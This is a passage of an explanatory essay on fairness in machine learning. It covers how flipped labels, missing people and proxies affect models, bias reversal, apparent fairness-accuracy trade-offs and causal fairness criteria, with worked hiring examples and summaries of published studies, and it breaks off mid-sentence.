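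### When a fairness constraint recovers the best model

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies a more general version of this example. It assumes that even the best classifier the features allow is wrong about a fixed share of people, which is 20% in the case above. Bias then affects only those members of the disadvantaged group who deserve a yes. Each has some chance of dropping out of the data ("under-representation bias"), of receiving a no instead ("labeling bias"), or both. Ordinary training on such data can produce a model that rejects the whole group.

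Blum and Stangl's remedy is to consider only classifiers whose equal opportunity difference is zero, and to choose the one with the fewest errors. This works even though it measures both on the biased data. The bias changes deserving women's labels from yes to no at random, so those who kept a yes label are a random sample of all deserving women. The best classifier accepts the same share of deserving men and deserving women, and it still appears to do so in the biased data. A classifier that rejects all women can satisfy the constraint only by rejecting all men too, which produces many errors on the men's correct labels.

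The men's data therefore hold the women's predictions in place, provided there are enough men. If the panel only flips labels and the best classifier is wrong about 20% of people, Blum and Stangl's condition for success simplifies to

share of deserved yeses flipped × women's share of applicants < 37.5%.

If half the applicants are women, the constraint raises the tipping point from 37.5% to 75%. If a third are women, the constraint recovers the best classifier at any level of flipping below 100%. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. It also shows that they remain sufficient when the classifier's error rate varies from person to person, up to a limit.

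The result depends on strong assumptions. The same share of each group must deserve a yes, and the features must be equally informative about both groups. The bias must also be random among the deserving members of the disadvantaged group, and I worry most about this assumption. Suppose the panel rejects every deserving mother but no other deserving woman, and the application form asks about children. A model that rejects all mothers then accepts every deserving woman labelled yes, so it satisfies the constraint. For the same reason, a perfect copy of the St George's panel would have an equal opportunity difference of zero. The constraint protects against prejudice that the features cannot predict, but they can predict much real prejudice.

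Blum and Stangl also write that demographic parity fails under both kinds of bias. This is true of deletions, which leave fewer promising women in the data, so even the best classifier selects women at a lower rate. But it seems wrong for flips alone. Flips don't change who applied or what is on their CVs, so the best classifier still selects men and women at equal rates. Sharma and Deshpande later worked out when a demographic parity constraint recovers the best classifier.

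### Flipped labels and missing people in real data

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested the two distortions on seven datasets common in fairness research. Five are tables, covering income, reoffending, local crime rates, employment and credit. The other two are collections of chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. The study used the income data twice, once to compare men with women and once to compare married with unmarried people.

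They set aside part of each dataset for testing. In the rest, they either removed a share of the disadvantaged group at random or flipped a share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable. They trained a model on the altered data, leaving out the protected attribute, and measured the equal opportunity difference on the untouched test data. They repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average differences, where 0.08 means 8 percentage points.

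| Data (groups compared) | Unaltered | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Income (marital status) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Reoffending (race) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Local crime (race) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Employment (race) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
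| Credit (age) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays (sex) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin conditions (skin tone) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data barely changed the gap. Removing the whole group caused a statistically significant increase in only two cases, the X-rays and the comparison of men's and women's incomes. For incomes, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21, presumably because some features relate to pay differently for women, so a model trained only on men makes more mistakes about women. Keeping a fifth of the women was evidently enough to prevent this. Flipping the labels of 20% of the high-earning women produced the same gap with every woman still in the data, and flipping all of their labels raised it to 0.55.

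These results measure the effect of added bias. Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased only in the sense that they added no bias to them. The reoffending data, for example, still have all the problems of using criminal records to measure crime.

### Why proxies matter

The damage from flipped labels varied widely between datasets, and proxies explain much of the variation. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. They measured how often it ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 for sex in the income data and above 0.99 for sex in the X-rays, but only about 0.7 for race in the reoffending and employment data. Flipping did the most damage where the scores were high, and its effect shrank when the researchers removed the strongest proxies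 one at a time.

The job example shows why. Suppose we add 1,000 men with the same CVs, 800 of whom also deserve a yes, and the panel flips 40% of the women's deserved yeses to noes. The women's recorded yes rate is then 48%. A model that can identify women rejects all of them and accepts all the men. If the model can't infer anyone's sex, it has only the combined rate of 64%, so it accepts everyone and the bias has no effect.

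But if the panel flips all the women's yeses, the combined rate is 40%, and a model without proxies rejects everybody. The equal opportunity difference is then zero, although the model has rejected 800 deserving men and 800 deserving women, so a small gap can mean that the harm has spread to both groups. Something like this happened in the employment data, where the model found fewer of the truly employed white people as flipping increased. Ceccon and colleagues write that unfairness grew with flipping in all their experiments, but in the reoffending data the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.15 when they flipped everything.

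Biased labels can also lead a model to develop its own proxies for group membership. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that outline objects in pictures. In one experiment, they shrank the hand-drawn outlines of women's faces but left the men's unchanged. Label bias of this kind made the groups easier to tell apart in the network's learned features. This makes sense, since a network that has to match two labelling standards does better if it can recognise which one applies.

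### Leaving the group out

If the labels for women are biased, a developer might do better to train only on men. Ceccon and colleagues tested this approach with 20% of the labels flipped. Leaving out the disadvantaged group reduced the average equal opportunity difference in six of the eight comparisons and slightly increased it in the other two. Most of these changes were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the results suggest only that leaving the group out was usually no worse. The clearest improvement was for marital status, where the difference fell by 0.13.

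Ceccon and colleagues recommend that developers with little reliable data about a disadvantaged group use it for testing instead of training. They also warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. Training on men alone makes sense only if the same features predict the same outcomes for women, and developers need data on women to check that.

### When missing people do matter

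Ceccon and colleagues removed people at random, which is the mildest kind of selection bias. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, compared it with two harsher kinds. They began with records of students in Portugal and at the Open University, in which men and women passed at similar rates. They treated these records as a fair world, distorted the training data in one of four ways, and tested the resulting models on undistorted records. Men did slightly worse in the original data, so the researchers gave them the role of the disadvantaged group:

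- For label bias, they subtracted a penalty from men's marks, with some random noise, before applying the pass mark.
- For random selection, they removed men regardless of their marks.
- For self-selection, they removed men with low marks more often than men with high marks. This imitates a field where only the best-qualified members of a group dare to apply.
- For "malicious" selection, they removed men who passed and women who failed.

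The penalty on men's marks badly harmed accuracy and fairness. In a social science course where only 12% of the students were men, overall accuracy barely changed, but the measures that separate the sexes still showed the harm. A developer who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss label bias against a small group.

Random selection had almost no effect beyond shrinking the dataset. Self-selection and malicious selection also had little effect on models trained on the two large Open University courses, except when malicious selection was extreme. Both kinds of selection became a serious problem when the researchers deleted the most useful features, such as records of how often students logged in, and kept only background facts such as region, age band and previous education.

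This is what we would expect from the tipping points. With good features, nearly all the students in most groups of similar students pass or nearly all fail, so a skewed sample rarely changes the majority. With weak features, many groups are split almost evenly, and the model relies more on a student's sex.

Small datasets were also more vulnerable. Self-selection made models less fair on the Portuguese data, which cover 649 students, and severe malicious selection harmed them too. Missing people therefore matter most when their absence depends on merit and the remaining data are too weak or too few to compensate. Leaving the men out entirely helped with self-selection in the large courses with weak features, but not in the small dataset.

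### Why faces were different

Early results from face analysis seem to contradict these findings. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two standard collections of test photographs. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, cites the study to argue that getting the training data right is crucial.

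I think the main difference is that a model trained on photographs has to learn which features to use, while a table already supplies them. A table of job applicants has a column for qualifications, and an engineering degree may well predict much the same thing for a woman as for a man. Blum and Stangl point out that if the same classifier is best for both the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, a developer can learn it from the advantaged group's data alone. With photographs, the patterns of light and shade that a network learns from pale faces may work badly on dark ones. The smile detector that improved with more photographs of women had the same problem.

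*Gender Shades* does not prove that training data caused the errors, because it tested finished products and did not examine their training data. Balancing the data may not fully correct such errors either. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) describes earlier work on systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. In that work, balancing the training data narrowed the gap between men and women, but the systems still separated matching from non-matching pairs more clearly for men.

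### When biased selection favours the group it harmed

A model trained on the repayment records of a bank that set a higher bar for women can end up favouring women. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) calls this "bias reversal". The reversal depends on the decision-maker having had information that is missing from the data.

For example, take men and women with identical CVs, of whom 70% of each sex would do the job well. An interview reveals which third of them have a 50% chance of doing well, which have 70% and which have 90%. A manager hires men whose chance is at least 60% but requires at least 80% from women. The files contain the CVs but not the interview results. What a model learns then depends on the label:

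| Label | People in the training data | Men's rate | Women's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did well in the job | Only those hired | 80% | 90% |
| Hired | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Hired and did well | All applicants | 53% | 30% |

A model trained on employees' performance overestimates both sexes, but women more, because the manager hired only the very best women. If the manager had treated women like men, both rates would have been 80%. A model trained on the hiring decisions instead inherits the manager's bias. So does a model trained with every rejected applicant counted as a failure, a practice that Rambachan and Roth say is common in some medical applications.

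They tested the idea on records of more than 350,000 searches by New York police under the city's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. Biased police search people from the disfavoured group on weaker grounds, so those searches turn up less contraband. To imitate different degrees of bias, the researchers discarded searches that were unlikely to find anything, but set a lower bar for keeping searches of African Americans. They also hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the final model. As the simulated bias increased, a model trained to predict contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model trained to predict searches placed more.

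Bias reversal requires an outcome measured without bias. If the manager who set the higher bar also marks down one in eight of the women who do well, the women's recorded rate falls from 90% to 79%, just below the men's. This is a serious limitation because performance ratings often come from the same people who make hiring decisions. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the model can use group membership or reconstruct it from proxies. If it can't, the effect may be in either direction.

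The reversal is still an error, since the women's true rate is 70%. It can also hurt a group that decision-makers have favoured. If a college sets a lower bar for some applicants, those it admits will tend to do worse than classmates with the same application forms, and a model trained on their results will give lower scores to later applicants like them.

### Why biased tests suggest a trade-off

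A model's measured accuracy depends on the labels used to test it, including in the many studies that report fairer models to be less accurate. In the earlier example, 800 of the 1,000 women deserve a yes. If the panel flips 40% of those yeses to noes, the recorded labels are 480 yeses and 520 noes.

| Model's answer | Agrees with the recorded labels | Correct about who would do well |
|---|---|---|
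| Accept all the women | 48% | 80% |
| Reject all the women | 52% | 20% |

If the model also accepts all the equally good men, accepting the women is fairer. It lowers accuracy among the women by four percentage points when measured against the recorded labels, but their actual accuracy rises by 60 points.

*Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) demonstrated the problem with simulated data, where the researchers knew both the true labels and the biased ones. They trained ordinary models and models that favoured equal selection rates. The fairer models sometimes looked less accurate on the biased labels but were more accurate on the true ones, and their advantage grew as the researchers added label bias. *ABCFair* (2024) reports the same pattern in real data about school performance with both kinds of label. The methods that seemed to have the best trade-off between accuracy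 and fairness on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

Legast and colleagues show that the type of bias determines which measurements a developer can trust. Label bias distorts accuracy and the equal opportunity difference, because both rely on the labels, but not demographic parity. Selection bias distorts all three, because it changes who is in the test set. A model with good features can learn to predict fairly even when trained on a skewed sample, then look unfair when the developer tests it on another skewed sample. Legast and colleagues conclude that selection bias is a bigger problem for testing models than for training them.

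This also makes it easy to correct a model wrongly. When Wick and colleagues made the training sample skewed as well as mislabelled, two methods that enforced equal selection rates on that sample overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. Favier and colleagues later explained such results mathematically. If selection rates would be equal in a fair world, equal rates are still the right goal when labels are flipped, because flipping labels doesn't change who is in the data. Skewing the sample by merit does change who is in the data, so a model that selects equal shares of each group in the sample will not select equal shares of each group in the real population.

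### When the labels are accurate

The trade-off can also be real. Suppose nobody flipped any labels, but a law had kept many women out of a training course that the job requires and the CV does not mention. Only 480 of the 1,000 women can do the job, compared with 800 of the 1,000 men. The training data are the same as when the panel flipped 40% of the women's yeses, so training produces the same model, which accepts all the men and rejects all the women.

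This time, rejecting all the women really is the right decision for 52% of them, and accepting them all would be right for only 48%. Better labels and a more careful test would not change the result. The 480 women who can do the job are still rejected, because the model cannot distinguish them from the other 520.

Wick and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in data about reoffending, where the recorded rates differ by race. They treated those records as the truth, then added label bias. Enforcing equal selection rates made the model less accurate until they had added enough bias, after which it made the model more accurate.

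The standard datasets may well contain historical bias of this kind before anyone alters them. In the income data, which come from the 1994 US census, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than $50,000.

The most useful change for the firm in the example would be to add a column showing who had completed the training. The model could then accept the 480 qualified women without anyone correcting a label or imposing a constraint. It would still select fewer women than men, because the law kept other women from qualifying.

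## Discrimination as a cause, and which causal paths a model may copy

Firms hire fewer women if selectors mark women down or if a law keeps women out of training, but these causes act at different stages. A causal diagram shows this difference. It has a point for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second even if everything else in the diagram stayed the same. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable can cause itself.

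A simple diagram of hiring has three variables: an applicant's sex, their years of experience and the score that past selectors gave them. One arrow runs from sex to the score, because the selectors marked women down for being women. Another runs from sex to experience, because earlier employers refused to hire women, and a third runs from experience to the score. Sex therefore affects the score along two causal paths, one direct and one through experience.

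Comparing hiring rates can miss what a diagram would show. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, invent an employer who hires the following shares of applicants:

| | With a conviction | Without a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |

In this example, the employer prefers men, and 99% of the men but only 1% of the women have a conviction. Within each sex, a conviction greatly reduces the chance of being hired. Yet the employer hires about 6% of all people with convictions and 5% of those without, so it seems not to discriminate against ex-offenders. These overall rates mislead because sex affects both convictions and hiring. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with convictions and 12.5% of those without.

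### A cause of the label can be a bad reason

Some researchers hope that models will become fairer if they use only features that cause an outcome and ignore those that are just correlated with it. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a firm whose successful employees often have degrees from prestigious universities. A causal analysis might show that their skills made them successful and the university's name did not matter.

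This is sensible advice if the label records how well people did the job. But if it records whom the firm hired, and the firm preferred graduates of famous universities, then prestige was a cause of the label. The methods in the survey select the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects, and discard the remaining features. If selectors rejected women for being women, sex is a direct cause of the label, so these methods will keep it.

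Methods that look for causes can even undo some of the benefit of deleting a column. In the earlier example of the girls' school, the panel took three points off every woman and never considered schools. Such a method would discard the school column, which only correlates with the penalty, and keep the sex column, which accounts for all of it.

Calling a relationship causal describes how the label came about. Even if the relationship is certain to persist, whether a firm may treat people the same way again is still an open moral and legal question.

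### The two paths in numbers

Suppose the past selectors used this formula, apart from some random variation:

score = 50 + 1.5 × years of experience − 6 if the applicant is a woman.

Half the applicants are women. The men have 8 years of experience on average and the women 6. The variance of experience across all applicants is 4. The average man scored 62 and the average woman 53. Of this 9-point gap, 6 points came from the direct penalty and 3 from the women's two fewer years of experience.

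A model trained on both sex and experience will learn the formula and repeat the whole gap. The developer can remove the direct path by having this model score everyone as a man. Experience keeps its proper weight of 1.5, and the gap falls to 3. The developer can remove the indirect path as well by crediting every woman with two extra years of experience, which brings the gap to zero.

Deleting the sex column before training does something else. Experience now also acts as a proxy for sex, because applicants with more of it are more likely to be men. The covariance between being a man and years of experience is ½ × ½ × 2 = 0.5, so the weight that best fits the old scores is

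1.5 + 6 × (0.5 / 4) = 2.25.

Two missing years at 2.25 points each make a gap of 4.5.

This model in effect uses experience as a proxy for sex and applies part of the penalty to each applicant accordingly. At 11 years of experience it gives everyone the score that selectors used to give a man, at 3 years the score they gave a woman, and at 7 years a score halfway between the two. Men with little experience therefore lose marks too.

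| Model | Average man's lead over average woman | Man's lead over a woman with equal experience |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both paths | 9 | 6 |
| Has no sex column | 4.5 | 0 |
| Removes the direct path | 3 | 0 |
| Removes both paths | 0 | −3 |

In the last row, a woman ranks three points above a man with the same experience. People who agree that employers wronged women in the past may still disagree about whether a firm that needs experienced staff should rank applicants this way.

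The more a model removes, the worse it fits the old scores. If the average score stays the same, mean squared error rises by 6.75 without the sex column, by 9 without the direct path and by 20.25 without either path. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), a review, likewise reports that blocking indirect paths through education or occupation hurts prediction more, because those paths carry predictive information. The loss from removing the direct path shouldn't worry the firm, since the penalty was unrelated to who could do the job. Experience may well be relevant, so removing its path could make the model worse at judging who can do the job.

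### Path-specific effects

*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) separates fairness criteria based on correlations, such as demographic parity, from those based on causes. The causal criteria differ mainly in which causal paths they allow.

Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along paths that people consider unacceptable. To measure the effect along one path, we change the attribute on that path only. In the hiring example, if the selectors took a woman for a man but her experience stayed the same, her score would rise by 6, which is the effect along the direct path. If they still saw a woman but she had the experience she would have had as a man, her score would rise by 3, which is the effect along the indirect path.

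Which paths are unacceptable depends on the job. In Nabi and Shpitser's example of a construction agency, sex should not affect hiring directly or through the number of children an applicant has, but it may affect hiring through a test of strength. For an accounting job, the path through the strength test would be unacceptable too.

Their method finds the best-fitting model whose effect along the forbidden paths stays within a chosen limit. They tried it on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with reoffending as the label. For illustration, they allowed race to have an effect through prior convictions and forbade only the direct path. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. Holding this figure between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas dropping race reduced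 it to 64.0%. Allowing the path through convictions is a large concession, since earlier policing may have affected who has a conviction.

Nabi and Shpitser point out that in a linear regression, the simplest version of the method, forcing the direct effect to zero during training is the same as dropping the protected attribute. In the hiring example, this removes the direct effect but leaves a gap of 4.5, where one might have expected 3, because the effect through experience is now 50% larger than it was in the original scores.

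The effects of different paths can also cancel out. If the women had four *more* years of experience than the men, they would gain 6 points from it and lose 6 to the penalty, so the average scores would be equal. *PopResume* (2026), which measures path-specific effects in AI systems that screen résumés, warns that an auditor who looks only at the total effect could wrongly call such a system fair. It therefore reports the direct effect separately and splits the indirect effect into one part that runs through legitimate qualifications and another through discriminatory proxies. It found some direct effects even when the résumés did not explicitly mention the applicant's group.

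### Resolving variables and the Berkeley case

In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of the women. Within departments, the gap disappeared or slightly favoured women. A larger share of the women than of the men had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

Two hypothetical departments are enough to reproduce these figures. Suppose one admits 60% of its applicants and the other 20%, regardless of sex. If 60 of 100 men apply to the easier department and 40 to the harder one, the departments admit 36 and 8 of them, or 44% of the men. If 75 of 200 women apply to the easier department and 125 to the harder one, the departments admit 45 and 25 of them, or 35% of the women.

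Whether Berkeley discriminated then depends on whether one accepts the path from sex through choice of department to admission. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call department choice a resolving variable, one that the protected attribute affects in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows "unresolved discrimination" if some path reaches it from the protected attribute without passing through a resolving variable. In the hiring example, the acceptable gap is 3 if experience is a resolving variable and zero if it isn't.

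*Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) applies the same idea to exams. A group may do worse on a question because fewer of its members have the ability the exam measures, in which case ability is a resolving variable. But if its members do worse than equally able people from another group, the question is unfair.

Kilbertus and colleagues call this approach sceptical. They also describe the opposite approach, which they call benevolent and which allows every path unless it passes through a proxy. They use "proxy" for something the protected attribute affects, such as a name, that should not influence the prediction. The two approaches often agree. If selectors learn an applicant's sex only from the name, and experience counts as legitimate, both leave a gap of 3. They differ over variables that nobody has classified as legitimate or as proxies, such as a career break.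 The sceptical approach blocks paths through these variables, while the benevolent approach allows them.

Removing only the unacceptable part of a feature may require using the protected attribute. Suppose an application form asks for the applicant's last salary. Salary depends on experience, which the firm accepts as a resolving variable, but employers also paid women £3,000 less than men with the same experience. A model that has sex as an input can add the £3,000 back to women's salaries. Without that input, the only principled choice is to discard salary, along with any legitimate information it contains.

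Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, in general, no test based only on the recorded variables can detect unresolved discrimination. They take two causal diagrams from earlier work by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro that can produce exactly the same data, and show that the most accurate predictor is free of unresolved discrimination in only one of them. The same difficulty arose with the unfair rejections and the training ban, which left identical counts of women hired. The proof requires some influences to cancel exactly. Assuming that they don't can make it possible to tell whether there is unresolved discrimination in some cases, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that exact cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors.

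### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a stricter criterion that blocks all paths. A prediction is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group, and had everything that depends on group membership changed accordingly. For a person with protected attribute *a*, features *x* and any other possible attribute *a*′, every possible prediction *y* must satisfy

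P(prediction is *y* if the attribute is *a*, given *x* and *a*) = P(prediction is *y* if the attribute is *a*′, given *x* and *a*).

Both sides describe the same person, whose actual record is *x* and *a*. Checking the condition takes three steps. Take a woman with 7 years of experience in the hiring example:

- Work out her background factors from her record. She has one year more than the average woman.
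- Change her sex in the diagram and leave those background factors alone.
- Recalculate everything that depends on sex. As a man, she would have one year more than the average man, or 9 years.

The model that removes both paths passes because it already counts her 7 years as 9, but the model that removes only the direct path fails because it would score her three points higher if she were a man.

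The easiest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect, but there may be none. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades for 21,790 American law students and judged that race and sex affected every available score. One version of their model therefore used an estimate of each student's underlying "knowledge", which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. A second version used only the part of each score that race and sex could not predict. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.929 for the first version and 0.918 for the second, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out race and sex, and 0.873 for one that included them.

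A model can violate counterfactual fairness even when it correctly predicts an accurate outcome label. Suppose a prejudiced employer refuses to hire a qualified woman, and she later defaults on a loan because she has no job. The label is accurate, but a man with the same qualifications would have got the job and repaid. A model that correctly predicts her default is therefore unfair to her under counterfactual fairness. The same prediction doesn't violate equal opportunity, because that criterion takes the label as given.

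Researchers disagree about how much the causal model adds. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva, who helped devise counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that different causal models can explain the same data but classify different predictors as counterfactually fair. Silva concludes that demographic parity alone guarantees nothing about individuals.

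The hiring example supports Silva on this point. Suppose a model raises men's scores for experience but lowers women's, with the constants set so that the two groups have the same distribution of scores. The model satisfies demographic parity. But a woman with more experience than most women gets a low score, and would have got a high one if she were a man. Rosenblatt's own goal, to preserve the order of people within each group, would exclude this model.

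### How fair labels can yield unfair predictions

A model can also discriminate when its labels do not. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives several ways this happens.

Rounding a model's predictions to pass or fail can widen a gap between groups. Suppose 51% of mathematics graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass a hiring test, and that 80% of the male applicants studied mathematics but only 20% of the female applicants did. The pass rates for men and women then differ by 1.2 percentage points. A model that predicts pass or fail from the degree will pass every mathematics graduate and fail every statistics graduate, which widens the gap to 60 points. If the model outputs the probability of passing instead, the average predictions for men and women differ by only 1.2 points.

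A biased feature can also create a gap in predictions. In a second example, half the men and half the women on a music course have high aptitude, and the final exam treats both sexes alike. But an earlier test passes all the high-aptitude men and only 90% of the high-aptitude women. A model that uses this test to predict the exam result will give women lower predictions on average, by 4 percentage points if it outputs probabilities, even though the labels show no gap between the sexes.

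Adding sex as a feature removes that gap. The model can then learn that failing the first test means less for a woman, and the predicted chance that a woman who failed it will pass the exam rises from 10% to 14%. For a woman who passed the first test, the predicted chance falls from 90.5% to 90.3%, and she might reasonably object. Ashurst and colleagues prove more generally that training gives a model with access to the protected attribute no incentive to add to the gap in the labels, provided that it rewards predicting the average label correctly.

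This applies only to the gap that the model adds. In the hiring example, where the labels are biased, including sex restores the full 9 points. Deciding whether to give a model the protected attribute therefore requires knowing something about the labels.

The last example resembles the case where the weight of experience rose to 2.25. Reviewers value degrees in mathematics and statistics equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. A model that uses only the degree gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. A check of average scores would show an improvement, because the gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, but the model now penalizes a statistics degree, which no reviewer considered inferior.

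The same thing can happen with fair labels. Suppose men get the extra marks because more of them can program, which the job requires, and the data don't record programming. Statisticians who can program then lose marks because fewer of their classmates can. A developer who has approved the path through degrees still needs to compare how much of the gap comes through that path in the model and in the labels.

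### Choosing a diagram

All of these criteria depend on having the right causal diagram. Some algorithms try to infer one from data, but they can disagree. *Causal Humility* (2026) compares three of them on the standard income data from the US census. One finds several paths from sex to salary, another finds a direct path from sex but none from race, and the third leaves most of the relationships unresolved. The paper concludes that no single result of this kind can justify a categorical claim that a discriminatory path is present or absent.

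The verdict on discrimination depends heavily on which causal diagram is used. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) describes two observers who interpret the same situation with different causal models. One model has no direct arrow from sex to the decision, and under it the causal gap between men and women is close to zero at most cut-offs. The gap is larger under the other model. Someone who objects to a direct effect may prefer the first model, but that preference is a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the data.

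Even with a correct diagram, the data may not determine how much of the gap is direct if something unrecorded, such as family wealth, affects both experience and the score. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the missing factor or finding a good stand-in for it. Failing that, one can sometimes calculate a range that must contain the effect. They reject deleting arrows until the effect can be calculated, because a model that is fair in a false diagram may well be unfair in the world. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, develops tools to measure how unfair a model becomes as the world departs from the assumed diagram.

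### Is sex a separate cause?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a more fundamental objection to the diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* A causal diagram assumes that one can change a single arrow without changing anything else, including what each variable means. They think this is false of sex, because many of its supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category.

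Their analogy is religion. One could draw a causal arrow from "Catholic" to "goes to Mass on Sunday", but Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. An individual Catholic can stay at home on Sundays and still be Catholic, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann likewise say that the view of mathematics as a subject for men is part of the social meaning of sex. Women would have applied to mathematics as often as men only in a different society, and how Berkeley would have treated them there may not tell us whether it discriminated in this one. They add that the indirect paths explain why the direct one is so objectionable. An employer who rejects people because he dislikes their attached earlobes is being irrational. But earlobes make no difference to anyone's schooling or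 career, so the rejection lacks the particular wrong of sex discrimination.

Kusner and colleagues had already responded to a related claim, that sex and race cannot be causes. In their view, "sex" in a diagram is shorthand for several more specific changes, some of which people can make. Audit studies, for example, change the sex that an employer perceives by changing the name on an application. This answer seems to work well for the direct path. The 6-point penalty has a clear meaning because the selectors could have read the same form under a man's name.

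That answer is weaker for the two missing years, because nobody knows what career a particular woman would have had as a man. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness requires first choosing which alternative worlds to consider. How much experience she would have had if earlier employers had been willing to hire women is an easier question to answer. It changes the employers' behaviour but not her sex, and records from firms that did hire women could help answer it.

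Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is still a reason not to call a variable "resolving" merely because it lies between sex and the decision. Women's choice of department, for example, may itself reflect the treatment that discrimination law exists to change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what makes up a social category, as a basis for debating which practices are wrong. They don't say how a university should score applicants in the meantime.

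### When a causal criterion makes everyone worse off

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, object to the results of these criteria. They consider a college that wants students who will graduate and may also want a diverse intake. They prove that, for almost every possible population, a policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness has an alternative that would be preferred by everyone who wants more graduates and is neutral or favourable towards diversity, however much they value diversity.

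Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated admissions at a college that knew only the race and test score of each of its 100,000 applicants. One group had fewer educational opportunities, which lowered its scores. The researchers required that race not affect admission through the path from opportunities to test scores, and the only policy that met this requirement was a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance.

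If the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90% chance, the criterion requires her chance to average 90% in the alternative world where race has a different effect on her score. She could have had any score in that world, so the average covers every score in the other group. Nobody has a chance above 90%, so the average can reach 90% only if everyone in the other group has exactly that chance. The same argument then applies in the other direction, so everybody ends up with the same chance, which the number of places determines. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

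This result does not apply to the hiring example because every woman there has exactly two years less experience than she would have as a man. Each woman therefore has a single male counterpart, and the firm can satisfy the criterion by setting the women's cut-off two years lower. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect it to be rare, since real disadvantages affect some people much more than others. The lottery result also assumes that the criterion must hold for each combination of recorded features. Some versions of path-specific fairness have a weaker requirement and do not lead to a lottery, but the policies they allow are still usually worse than an available alternative.

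A defender of causal criteria can reply that the proof applies only to people who judge a policy by who gets in. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect admission might not prefer the alternative, even if it produced more graduates and a more diverse class. But a lottery would be hard to defend on behalf of a disadvantaged group that would get more places and more degrees under another policy.

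Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead have the college decide how much it values graduation and diversity, then choose the policy with the best expected results. This still requires causal knowledge, because the college has to estimate who would graduate if admitted. The efficient policies have a separate cut-off for each group, so the college would have to openly consider race.

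## When a pattern was true once but may not be true now

A firm has application files from 1985, when its managers hired 50% of the men and 30% of the women with the same qualifications. It wants to train a model on those files and use it in 2026. Three different claims about the gap are easy to confuse:

- The gap exists in the old files.
- It exists in the world today.
- It will exist once the model makes the decisions.

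Write *x* for an applicant's features and read the vertical bar as "given". The claim about the files is that

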